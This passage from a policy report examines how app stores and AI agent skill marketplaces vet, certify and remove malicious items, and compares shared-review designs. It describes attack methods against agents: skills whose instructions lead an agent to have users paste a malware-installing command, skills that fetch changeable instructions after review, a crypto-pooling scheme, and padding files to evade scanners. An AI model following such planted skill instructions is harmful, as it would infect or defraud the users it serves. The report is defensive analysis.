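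GlassWorm's attackers also had little reason to move to another store. Once an extension from Open VSX ran, it could install the malware in every compatible editor on the computer, including Microsoft's VS Code. A programmer who worked in VS Code but had tried Cursor once could be infected through Open VSX, the store Cursor uses. On computers like that, security depends on the weakest store, as in the weakest-link model.

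Open VSX's audience was also growing, so a steady number of attacks could hide a lower success rate. Loungou (2026), in *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads*, lists Amazon's and Google's AI coding tools among the products that now rely on it. The most useful figure would be the number of uploads that the new checks blocked each month, which the Eclipse Foundation could count. The reports for January to April cover only Open VSX, so they can't show whether attackers sent more extensions to Microsoft's store in those months.

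### ClawHub after ClawHavoc

ClawHub tightened its rules twice in 2026. In February, after ClawHavoc had filled it with malicious skills, it added screening by VirusTotal and by its own review tool, ClawScan. On June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would help document what each skill does and run a scanner on every skill.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at what still got through between February and May, and describes five harmful skills that the new screening had not blocked. It also cites an estimate by another company, Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its five examples can't be turned into a rate to compare with the 17%.

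Two of the five closely followed ClawHavoc's method. An account published them on May 17 as assistants for TradingView, a site for following financial markets. The instructions in each required the agent to complete a setup step first, which led to a web page with a command to paste into the computer's terminal. The command installed a program that steals data from Macs. The attackers had changed the server and the final program but kept the same disguise. More than 300 skills in the original wave had used this trick, yet ClawHub's automated review passed one of the two and had no verdict on the other.

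The third skill, omnicogg, put its malicious command at the start of a text file and then added 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but in mid-May it was still available for download, with a clean result from VirusTotal. Its malware came from a server that the first wave had used. That server was still supplying new skills more than three months after researchers exposed it.

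The remaining two skills made money without installing conventional malware. Money-radar claimed to compare banks and brokers but told the agent always to use the publisher's referral links, which it downloaded from the publisher's site each time, so the publisher could change the advice after the skill passed review. Letssendit had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before distributing any to them. Screening for known malware may push attackers towards schemes like these, but two examples are too few to establish that it did.

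OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi, the company that named ClawHavoc. The two companies' reports are therefore not commercially independent.

These cases show that some attackers stayed on ClawHub after it tightened its rules, but not how many left. Between early February and the end of May, the share of ClawHub's skills found to be malicious fell sharply, though the two counts used different methods. The catalogue also grew about seventeenfold, and the number of malicious skills rose. The lower percentage suggests that someone choosing a skill at random was less likely to get a malicious one, but it is weak evidence of how many attackers were active.

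No one has published a matching count from other skill marketplaces for the same months. The publisher who impersonated 85 brands on skillsmp was active there in January, before ClawHub began screening, so the screening can't have prompted the impersonation. The attacker who spread "improved" versions of popular skills on GitHub started in July, after both of ClawHub's changes. That timing is consistent with an attacker moving away from ClawHub because of its stricter rules, but no public evidence links this one to an account that ClawHub had banned. A proper test would count malicious skills on a marketplace such as LobeHub in January and again in April, using the same method.

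The NVIDIA scanner came too late to be included in Unit 42's study. It checks every skill, but may have less effect than that suggests. It flags nearly half the catalogue, far too much for ClawHub to block, so its effect depends on which warnings lead to a hold or a human review.

### Android developer verification

In August 2025 Google announced that phones running its certified version of Android would install only apps from developers who had verified their identity with Google, wherever the user got the app. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the rule to other countries from 2027. A publisher can't get around such a rule by moving to another app store, just as spammers couldn't have avoided a price rise that covered every domain ending. Google later said that experienced users would still be able to install unverified apps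 after extra warnings, so scammers could still talk victims through those warnings.

When Google announced the rule, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from websites and other internet sources than in apps from Google Play. That figure predates the rule, so it can't show the rule's effect. The ratio also depends heavily on how it is measured. In Kotzias and colleagues' 2019 phone data, app files that came through a web browser were about six times as likely to be unwanted as those from Google Play.

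The schedule could still make this a better test than any of the software cases above, because some countries are due to change before others. Researchers could compare infections in Brazil before and after the rule with infections over the same months in countries where it had not yet started. If infections fell in Brazil but rose in neighbouring countries, attackers had probably changed their targets. If apps from verified accounts began to carry more malware, attackers had probably started to buy or steal identities. On Google's timetable the rule would have been in force for about three months at most by early December 2026, which may be too short to show its effect. The spammers in the .cn case took half that time to use up their old domains, and some harmful apps were already on people's phones when Google's rule was due to begin.

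## The record of shared review and certification schemes

Google's verification rule covers every Android store because Google decides which phones it certifies. Gatekeepers with less power have to agree to share things such as scan results, minimum rules or a reviewer. Several have had such arrangements for years, but few have measured whether users became safer.

### The App Defense Alliance

In 2019, Google launched the App Defense Alliance with the security companies ESET, Lookout and Zimperium to catch more malware before it reached Android phones (Google, 2019). While a new app waits to go live on Google Play, Google's Play Protect system exchanges data about it with the partners' scanners, and the partners study the results. Google has said this covers thousands of apps a day. McAfee and Trend Micro joined in 2022, according to 9to5Google.

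Combining scanners is useful when each detects different things, as ClawHub's do. Here, several companies pool their knowledge for one store. A publisher that Google refuses can still submit the same app to another store, which gets no warning through this arrangement. The partners sell phone security software, so what they learn may protect their own customers who use other stores.

Google credits the alliance with reducing the risk from malware. Google's published total of blocked apps isn't enough to confirm this, because it doesn't separate out the apps that only a partner's scanner caught.

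The alliance separately certifies apps through its Mobile Application Security Assessment. A developer hires an authorised lab to test the app against requirements drawn from a public standard by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and then fixes whatever fails. The requirements mostly concern how well an app protects its users from outsiders, for example by storing passwords safely and encrypting its connections. The imaginary invoice-sorter could do well on this test and still send stolen attachments over an encrypted connection.

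Google no longer runs the alliance alone. The Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Migrates Under Joint Development Foundation* (2023) announced that the alliance had moved to a body within the foundation, with a steering committee of Google, Meta and Microsoft. In May 2026 the chair was from Meta and the vice chair from Google. The companies that oversee the scheme therefore also run some of the largest platforms that might rely on it.

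The first public directory of certified apps opened that month with 45 entries and eight authorised labs, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026). The large stores list millions of apps. The foundation argues that a common certificate saves money, because developers often pay for a separate one on each platform. It will do so only if the platforms accept it in place of their own checks. The announcement includes no evidence that certified apps have fewer security failures than others. Assessments for AI and desktop software are still in development.

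### The UK's voluntary code

The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023), first published in December 2022, sets a minimum standard for stores serving phones, computers, televisions, games consoles, voice assistants and wearable devices. Under the code, operators should publish their security requirements, check every app and update against them, and give users and researchers a way to report malicious apps.

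Once an operator has verified that an app is clearly malicious, it has 48 hours to make the app unavailable. It should then look at other apps from the same account. The developer has seven days to challenge the removal. Within 30 days, the operator must also notify people who installed the app and link to instructions for deleting it. Few agent marketplaces make comparable promises to their users.

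However, the 48 hours start only when the operator itself verifies that an app is malicious. A store that kept a malicious app listed for more than a year after another store had removed it, as Edge's did, could still comply with the code because it had not verified that the app was malicious. None of the eight principles requires an operator to tell other stores what it has removed, or to investigate apps that other stores have removed.

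Compliance with the UK's app store code of practice is voluntary. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views on app security and privacy* (2022) presented the code as the first national attempt at a baseline for app security and privacy. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New app store code of practice*, the government planned to ask large technology companies for confidential reports on their compliance. Operators submitted reports in 2023. The government concluded that they had made progress, but several had met obstacles or found parts of the code unclear. It amended the code, extended the deadline to June 2024, and promised to review adherence after that.

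The published evidence concerns developers rather than stores. *App developer survey* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covered 600 developers in late 2023. Only 16% had heard of the code. For several of its principles, more than 80% said their practices matched the code in all their apps, and for others between 50% and 60% did. Since most didn't know about the code, it can't have caused much of that agreement. Twelve developers said they gave more weight to guidance from store operators, who decide whether an app gets published.

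In December 2024, the UK government added this survey and one of consumers to its *App security and privacy* (2022) page. Neither survey could establish whether operators removed malicious apps within 48 hours, and no public finding on operators' compliance appears to have followed. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has legal powers over Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, but its *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) describes a regime designed to promote competition.

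### Apple's notarisation in the EU

The judge in the Epic trial thought Apple could review apps that other stores distribute, and Apple now does this in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, requires Apple to let iPhone users install apps from rival stores and from developers' websites. All these apps must first pass notarisation, a basic review by Apple that combines automated and human checks.

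Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* lists what notarisation covers. An app must work and accurately describe its developer, functions, and costs. It can't spread malware, download executable code, or collect private data without the user's knowledge. Apps in Apple's own store must also meet rules on content and commerce.

Rival stores write their own content rules. Apple expects them to moderate what they list and act against scams, according to its *Getting started as an alternative app marketplace in the European Union*. To qualify, an operator needs to meet only one of seven conditions, such as a stock market listing, venture funding, a financial audit or a $1 million letter of credit. These conditions help identify established organisations but don't test whether an operator can recognise malware, so users of a small store depend mainly on Apple's check.

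An early dispute over content arose in February 2025, when a rival store called AltStore began distributing Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, which Apple bans from its own store. Apple told RTÉ that it was "deeply concerned" about the risks to users, especially children. Hot Tub's developer had found a store with more permissive content rules, but the app still had to pass the security check. The design thus lets lawful developers leave a strict store without letting malicious ones avoid that check by switching stores.

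Notarisation also speeds up removal. If Apple finds known malware in an app, it can stop installed copies from opening and block new installations, whichever store the app came from. Most agent marketplaces can't do this.

Apple can use the same power for other purposes. In August 2025 iTorrent, an app for downloading files through the BitTorrent network, became unavailable on AltStore. At first Apple gave neither the developer nor AltStore a reason, according to TorrentFreak's *Apple Revokes EU Distribution Rights for Torrent Client*. It later told 9to5Mac that it had withdrawn notarisation to comply with rules on government sanctions (*Torrent app unavailable at AltStore PAL following apparent notarization revocation by Apple*). That explanation may well be right, but neither AltStore nor the developer could appeal to a different reviewer.

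Apple reviews apps for stores that compete with its own, a process called notarisation, and since October 2026 it has charged a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store. *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025), by the free-expression group Article 19, asks the European Commission to investigate notarisation itself, which the Commission had left open when it investigated Apple's business terms.

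In August, Apple (2026) announced new terms that it said resolved its disagreements with the European Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. *Apple changes app distribution terms to end EU fight over DMA compliance* (Crofts, 2026) reported that the Commission welcomed the change and would monitor how Apple carried it out. The new terms left notarisation in place (The Next Web, 2026).

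Nobody appears to have published malware rates for the rival stores, so the effect of Apple's notarisation check on harm is unknown. The check does miss some malicious apps. In April 2026 the security company Kaspersky described 26 fake cryptocurrency wallets in Apple's own store, whose review includes notarisation. According to The Hacker News' *Apple App Store* news page, the apps sent users to web pages that imitated the store and offered tampered versions of real wallets. Most of the harm therefore came from outside the code Apple had reviewed.

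### Medical devices and their private assessors

An instructive failure of shared certification comes from medical devices in the EU. A company that wants to sell a hip implant there needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has approved to assess products. The manufacturer pays for the assessment and may choose a notified body in any member state, as long as it is approved for that type of device. A certificate from any of them lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU.

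A device maker can choose a lenient assessor without losing potential customers, because every assessor's certificate gives access to the same market, whereas an app publisher who chooses a lenient store usually gives up the strict store's users. In the earlier formula for an attacker's gain, N is therefore the same for every assessor, and the applicant need only compare the chance of passing and the cost. The mark carries the assessor's four-digit number, but few patients could tell a strict assessor's number from a lenient one's. Users in Lerner and Tirole's model discount a lenient reviewer's approval, but that offers little protection here.

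In 2012 reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested the system undercover. They invented a company and a metal-on-metal hip implant. The implant's technical file resembled that of a real hip, the ASR, which its maker had recalled in 2010 because too many failed. A notified body in Slovakia was prepared to approve the invented implant, according to Deborah Cohen's account in the BMJ. One assessor told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

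The test showed that an applicant with a bad product could find a willing assessor, but not how many real manufacturers looked for one. An encouraging reply to a prospective customer is also weaker evidence than a signed certificate.

The breast implant scandal is often cited alongside the fake hip, but it involved a different failure. TÜV Rheinland, a large German assessor, certified implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP then filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved file. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, surgeons had placed PIP implants in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

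According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before inspectors arrived. The court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent.

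Nothing in that history suggests that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency. PIP obtained approval for one product and sold another, as a publisher does when it adds a harmful line to an approved skill. A stricter assessor reading the same file would also have been fooled unless it had returned unannounced and opened an implant.

The EU tightened both the supervision of assessors and their methods. Under rules from 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in examining an organisation that wants to become a notified body. Otherwise, a lenient national authority could approve lenient assessors for the whole EU. The Commission also recommended surprise audits that year. A new regulation made them compulsory at least once every five years from May 2021, and required every existing notified body to reapply for approval.

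The regulation also addresses forum shopping directly. The older rules already banned manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once and required those bodies to tell one another about refusals. But a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw its application first and start again with another body. Notified bodies must now report such withdrawals to one another, and manufacturers must declare earlier withdrawals and refusals when they apply. The EU database meant to carry the reports was years late, and its section on certificates was due to become compulsory only in May 2026.

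Stricter supervision reduced the capacity to assess devices. About 80 notified bodies assessed medical devices when the implant scandal broke, and only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect. Manufacturers queued for assessments, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to as late as the end of 2028. It is hard to measure whether patients became safer, partly because the EU lacked a complete register of devices against which to count failures.

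Computer security has a similar system. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, manufacturers pay licensed labs to test their products. *sec-certs* (2023) found that products certified under more demanding requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, for most of the types of requirement it examined. This may be because careful manufacturers ask for more demanding evaluations. The result also doesn't compare labs, so it can't show whether manufacturers picked lenient ones. The paper does describe the payments as a conflict of interest that encourages labs to certify products that should fail.

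### Comparing the four designs

The table sets out how each design treats a publisher who wants an easier review.

| Design | Example | Who pays | Who checks the reviewer | Can a publisher find an easier review? | Effect of one removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | App Defense Alliance scans | Google and its partners | Google | Yes, at another store | Google Play only |
| Shared minimum | UK code | Each store | Government, through voluntary reports | Yes, wherever a store does no more than the minimum | That store only |
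| Shared reviewer | Apple's notarisation | Apple, which charges commission | European Commission, so far mainly on competition | No, for the basic check | Every store |
| Competing reviewers under one standard | Notified bodies | The manufacturer | National authorities, with outside experts since 2013 | Yes, at another assessor | The whole EU market |

Competing reviewers need the closest supervision because applicants can seek out the most careless one. Suppose 50 assessors apply the same standard, and 49 of them wrongly pass 2% of bad products while one wrongly passes half. A bad product has about a 3% chance of passing if the applicant picks an assessor at random, but a 50% chance if the applicant knows which one is careless. An audit that reported the average would make the system look sound, so the supervisor has to find and remove the worst assessor. A store that accepted these certificates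 would face the same 50% risk from that assessor, even if its own checks had been much stricter.

When stores share a reviewer, attackers can't seek out a more lenient one, but a harmful item that the reviewer wrongly passes gets into every store. Suppose a strict store wrongly passes 10% of harmful items, a lenient one passes 90%, and their mistakes are independent. An attacker who submits a harmful item to both has a 91% chance of getting it into at least one. If both stores instead rely on a reviewer as good as the strict store's, the chance falls to 10%, but an item that passes gets into both.

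Shared review helps less when the stores are already equally good at vetting. If two independent stores each wrongly pass 10% of bad items, an attacker has a 19% chance of getting into at least one and a 1% chance of getting into both. With a shared reviewer that has the same error rate, both chances are 10%, and the expected number of listings is the same. Shared review therefore helps most where stores differ widely in quality. Where they don't, its main advantage is that it can withdraw an item from all stores at once.

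Sharing information costs the least and leaves each store free to decide, so a store can ignore what it receives. It helps stores remove bad listings sooner but does little to keep them from being listed. A shared minimum standard could make entry stricter, but the UK's version has no published test of whether stores meet it.

The device rules on withdrawn applications come closest to remedying forum shopping, because they give each assessor the applicant's history with the others. They work only if the applicant keeps the same identity. An implant maker is a registered company with a factory, so it can't easily reapply under another name. An attacker with dozens of throwaway accounts, like the group behind StegoAd, could claim on each new application that it had never been refused.

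## Shared certification for AI agents

Agent marketplaces use the same file format for skills but have no shared check on what the files contain, so an attacker can submit the same malicious skill to all of them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms support the format, and users have installed skills nearly 280 million times.

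Anthropic gave the Linux Foundation the Agent Skills name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation, but no registry, scanner or list of approved publishers, so the transfer added no security check. Anthropic's proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, and numbered releases of the specification. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the specification had no version number at the time of the transfer, so an assessor couldn't have said which version it tested a skill against.

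The specification is also "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified, according to Willison (2025) in *Agent Skills*. His example was a field where programs can store properties that the specification doesn't define. A marketplace could put a certificate number there, but other marketplaces and agents would be free to ignore it.

The foundation could still become the place where stores agree on checks. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that a steering committee from several companies will guide the format. On the day of the transfer, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also took on OpenSandbox, an Alibaba project for running agents safely. OpenSandbox could limit the damage from a bad skill wherever the user found it. One of the foundation's working groups also plans an industry benchmark for secure agent operation.

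Besides a common format, stores could also share publishers' identities, scan results, lists of removed items, and certificates of how an agent behaves.

### Publisher identity

A store can act on another store's ban only if it can recognise the banned publisher. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check, helps with part of this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, suggests that publishers sign each release of a tool and that registries let agents check the signature before using the tool. An attacker who took over an abandoned GitHub username could then no longer pass off new files as the original author's.

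Signatures would do little about the publisher of the imaginary invoice-sorter, who can sign the skill truthfully and make a new key for free after a ban. Somebody has to check who owns the key. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term identity binding for confirming a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. The identity needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, for example for a legal claim. Chan and colleagues see this privacy as important because losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

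If every store required a verified identity and told the others about bans, displacement would become much harder, because a banned publisher would need a new identity before moving. Forum shopping by newcomers would continue, since they have clean records everywhere. Removal lag would shrink only if a ban in one store led the others to check the same publisher's listings. Attackers could also still use stolen accounts, as those behind GlassWorm did.

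One person can also control many identities. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per owner. One remedy they list is a single root credential per person, but they note that the usual checks, such as identity documents and phone numbers, are hard to scale.

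On November 10, 2026, the Linux Foundation took on Agent Name Service, an open standard that ties an agent's name to a web domain and uses the certificates that websites already have. The standard specifies a public log and monitoring for unauthorised changes. Eleven organisations support it, and an agent directory run by the AGNTCY project can already verify these identities. That directory therefore relies on an outside check, but the check covers only identity, and a banned publisher could buy another domain for a few dollars.

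The US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper in February 2026 on how identity and access rules should apply to agents. According to *Why We Need 'Know Your Agent' Standards Now* (Tome, 2026), NIST wants companies to manage agents like any other identity in their systems. That would help a finance team find out which agent had accessed its files, but it wouldn't help a marketplace decide whether to trust a publisher. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked for comments on agent security, due by March 9.

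Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for agent identity mature but see no issuer that everyone trusts. They compare this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Nobody has the authority or funding to do the same for agents, and they suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to try.

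### Scan results and removal lists

A store could look up a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, to see what other stores' scanners had found. Records of refusals would be the most useful, because they would reveal publishers who tried a strict store before a lenient one, or who moved after a store tightened its rules. They wouldn't reveal publishers who went straight to the lenient store, because there would be no earlier result.

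A removal list covers items that a store accepted and later took down. It directly addresses slow removal, such as the average of 551 days that some malicious extensions stayed on Edge, but does little to stop bad actors from submitting to the most lenient store.

Reid and colleagues found no existing way to halt a failure that spreads across several registries. Individual registries can withdraw a bad release, stock exchanges can suspend trading, and computer emergency teams coordinate their responses, but no standards body has brought agent operators together to combine these measures. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt on every operator's platform. An operator that reported an honest developer by mistake might be liable for sales lost in stores it doesn't run.

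### Certifying how an agent behaves

The main certificate for agents is AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. The controls address problems that ordinary security audits leave out, such as prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. An outside auditor reviews the evidence once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter.

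Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor, was the first firm AIUC authorised to do the audits. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation on November 4. Certified companies include Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for audit firms, and KPMG. BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, joined them in November (Bramwell, 2026). Each of the three announced it was the first in its category, which suggests that certificates are still rare.

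Other organisations have begun to build on AIUC-1. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a joint assessment by AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common audit of a service provider's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, has let companies listed on STAR, its public register of cloud and AI providers, display the AIUC-1 mark since June 30. The alliance is recognising another body's approval, but it also helped to develop AIUC-1, and STAR does not distribute software. No agent marketplace appears to accept another marketplace's approval in place of its own check.

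The Cloud Security Alliance recommends AIUC-1 to companies in regulated industries and companies whose customers ask for proof of good governance. The publisher of invoice-sorter has no reason to apply. A certificate would affect attackers only if stores or agents refused everything that lacked one. Such a rule would end forum shopping among participating stores, though attackers could still move to stores outside the scheme. Withdrawing a certificate could end removal lag at stores that checked for withdrawals.

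Assessing every skill this way would be very expensive. At one hour each, the million skills already published would take 500 people a year of full-time work. It is more practical to assess in detail only the few agents with broad access to money or confidential files, and to run cheap automated checks on the rest.

Chan and colleagues suggest certifying specific claims, such as which tools an agent can use and how it handles sensitive information. For invoice-sorter, a useful claim would be that it sends data only to the company's shared drive. An automated test could show that this claim is false. A claim that the skill is safe would be much harder to test, and Chan and colleagues warn that certifying properties nobody can verify gives people a false sense of security.

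### One skill in four stores

Suppose the skill invoice-sorter enters four stores on the same day. The figures are invented. The third column gives the day each store would find and remove the skill on its own. With shared removals, the other three stores remove it one day after the first does.

| Store | Installs a day | Day of removal without sharing | Installs with no sharing | Installs with shared removals |
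|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict store | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Large index | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Small index | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 240 |
| Unreviewed directory | 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Total | 350 | | 6,600 | 1,900 |

Without sharing, the strict store has more than half of the daily installs but only 15% of total installs, because it acts much sooner. Sharing removals cuts total installs by 71%.

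As in the earlier two-store calculation, the attacker can respond by not listing the skill in the strict store. The large index then finds the skill first, on day 20, and the other two remove it on day 21, after 3,050 installs. Skipping the strict store now gains the attacker 1,150 installs, whereas without sharing it would have lost 1,000. Users are still better off than they would be without sharing.

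If the shared list contains only fingerprints, the attacker can also respond by rewording the skill and uploading the slightly different file as soon as the stores remove the last one. Four rounds would take 24 days and bring 7,600 installs, more than the original skill got with no sharing. The list would work better if it also named the attacker's account and the outside address that receives the attachments.

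Now suppose all four stores require a certificate from one assessor. If the assessor notices the instruction to forward attachments, nobody installs the skill, and the attacker gains nothing by avoiding the strict store. If the assessor misses it, the skill enters all four stores. The strict store finds it on day 5, the assessor withdraws the certificate, and the other stores remove the skill a day later, again after 1,900 installs. An assessor that missed one such skill in ten would allow an average of 190 installs per skill. This comparison is biased toward certification because the other two cases assume that every store had already let the skill in.

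Certification also depends on every store taking part. If the small index stays out, the attacker can list the skill there without a certificate and collect 2,400 installs, more than with a removal list that all four stores use. A removal list used by only the other three stores would allow 4,060 installs.

None of the three arrangements stops copies that are already installed, which could number up to 1,900 even with shared removals. To stop them, each agent would have to check the list before loading a skill.

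### Minimum duties for every store

Bouzoukas proposes rules that each marketplace would follow on its own, without having to accept anyone else's verdict. A marketplace should be able to show that it:

1. verifies who published an extension and tracks its versions, so that uploading it again doesn't hide its source;
2. discloses in plain language what the extension can access, and grants only the permissions it needs;
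3. restricts risky actions by default;
4. gives users a readable record of what ran, what access it used and what it changed;
5. can switch off an extension, or one of its permissions, so that it really stops;
6. removes abusive extensions within a stated time and notifies the people affected.

Bouzoukas aims to contain damage quickly and leave clear evidence. After the supplier's call about a forwarded attachment, the finance team should be able to see in the marketplace's own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped.

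An agent maker's own store could meet these duties more easily than an index that serves 70 different agents. The index has no contact with a skill after installation, so it can't restrict the skill's actions, record them or switch the skill off. The agent's maker would have to share responsibility for those three duties.

Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish the share of their extensions that have a verified publisher and clear access disclosures, and the typical time they take to disable an extension and to remove it once they have judged it malicious. Independent reviewers would check samples of the underlying records. Publishing the response times would give outsiders some of the missing evidence on removal lag. It would also let attackers see which store was slowest, although a company's security team could use the same figures to block that store and so reduce its audience.

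Bouzoukas suggests enforcement through consumer protection agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, and through public procurement. A government department could refuse any agent whose marketplace couldn't produce the records, which would put pressure on suppliers to governments but not on a hobbyist's directory.

Customers can also apply pressure through their agents. Chan and colleagues compare a certificate for agents with the warning that browsers show for unencrypted websites. The Australian report makes no policy recommendations but lists a similar option, in which companies let their agents interact only through infrastructure the companies trust. An agent that refused uncertified skills by default would deprive a lenient store of much of its audience, whether or not the store agreed. It would also give the agent's maker some of the power Apple has over iPhone apps.

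### Changes after approval

A certificate covers only what the assessor examined, but skills and agents keep changing afterward. Under AIUC-1's quarterly testing, a harmful change could go undetected for about three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit.

Tying each certificate to a file's fingerprint would solve part of this, since any edit would require a new certificate. That could mean a lot of reassessment, because tools written by coding agents are probably quick to revise and have become common. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found signs of AI authorship on 6% of tool servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. Automated checks would have to handle most updates, with people reviewing only those that would give a tool new access.

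Certificates could also expire quickly. Reid and colleagues explain that decentralised identity systems already use short-lived credentials, because they have no reliable way to notify everyone that a credential is no longer valid. They find that short-lived credentials suit long-running agents badly. They might suit skills better, because an agent reads a skill's folder each time it uses the skill and could check the certificate then.

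Fingerprints don't help with a skill that fetches its instructions from a web page, or with a tool server on the developer's own computer. A better defence is for the agent to enforce the claims in the certificate. If the agent blocked every connection except the ones the publisher had declared, invoice-sorter couldn't send attachments to a new address, whatever instructions it fetched from the web page.

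### Mistakes that spread

Sharing verdicts also spreads mistakes. If the strict store in the example wrongly removed an honest invoice skill, the developer would lose 200 installs a day. If stores shared removals, the developer would lose 350 a day until they corrected the mistake. Scanners disagree so often that automatically sharing every flag would make such mistakes routine.

Stores could avoid most of this by sharing evidence and letting each store decide what to do with it. A flag from one scanner might lead another store to scan the file again. If a person had confirmed a removal and attached the harmful line, other stores might be justified in hiding the item at once. Stores would have to share corrections through the same list as removals, and developers would need one place to appeal. The drawback is that a careless store could ignore the evidence and remain slow to remove harmful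 items.

### One certifier or several

A single standard could protect large companies from smaller rivals. Bouzoukas accepts that minimum standards can become a barrier when compliance turns into a proprietary badge, but argues that small marketplaces can manage the basic duties and that outside reviewers can verify them without special access. This argument is convincing for disclosures and notices to users, but less so for a working kill switch, which a volunteer-run index can't build alone. Free, automated certificates would lower the cost, as they did for websites.

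A single certifier is also a single point of failure, since an attacker who stole its signing key could approve anything. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs based on certificate authorities would inherit those authorities' known weaknesses. A public log of every certificate would let outsiders spot any that the certifier didn't mean to issue. Stores could also keep their own checks. If a certifier passes 10% of malicious skills and a store's scanner independently passes half, only 5% get through both, compared with 10% if the store drops its scanner to save money.

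Competing certifiers would avoid dependence on a single one, but publishers could then look for the most lenient, as device makers could with Europe's notified bodies. Zeltser thinks AIUC-1 leaves room for this. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers, and could certify a carefully built product while selling a carelessly built one under the same brand. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. However, AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a lenient auditor could help a vendor only with the document review.

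That arrangement concentrates power in AIUC, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. This gives them a reason to be strict, but only about failures that customers notice and file claims for.

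Chan and colleagues use website privacy seals as a warning for agent certification. The certifier TRUSTe often did no checks at all, and a 2009 study by Edelman, which they cite, found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a badge that was easy to get.

Chan and colleagues suggest supervising the certifiers. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. It covers audits of how a company manages AI, so meeting it wouldn't show whether a certifier can recognise a malicious skill. A supervisor could test that by submitting known malicious skills to every certifier, as Lindorfer and colleagues did with Android stores. Before publishing the results, the supervisor would have to suspend the certifiers that failed, or attackers would learn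 where to apply.
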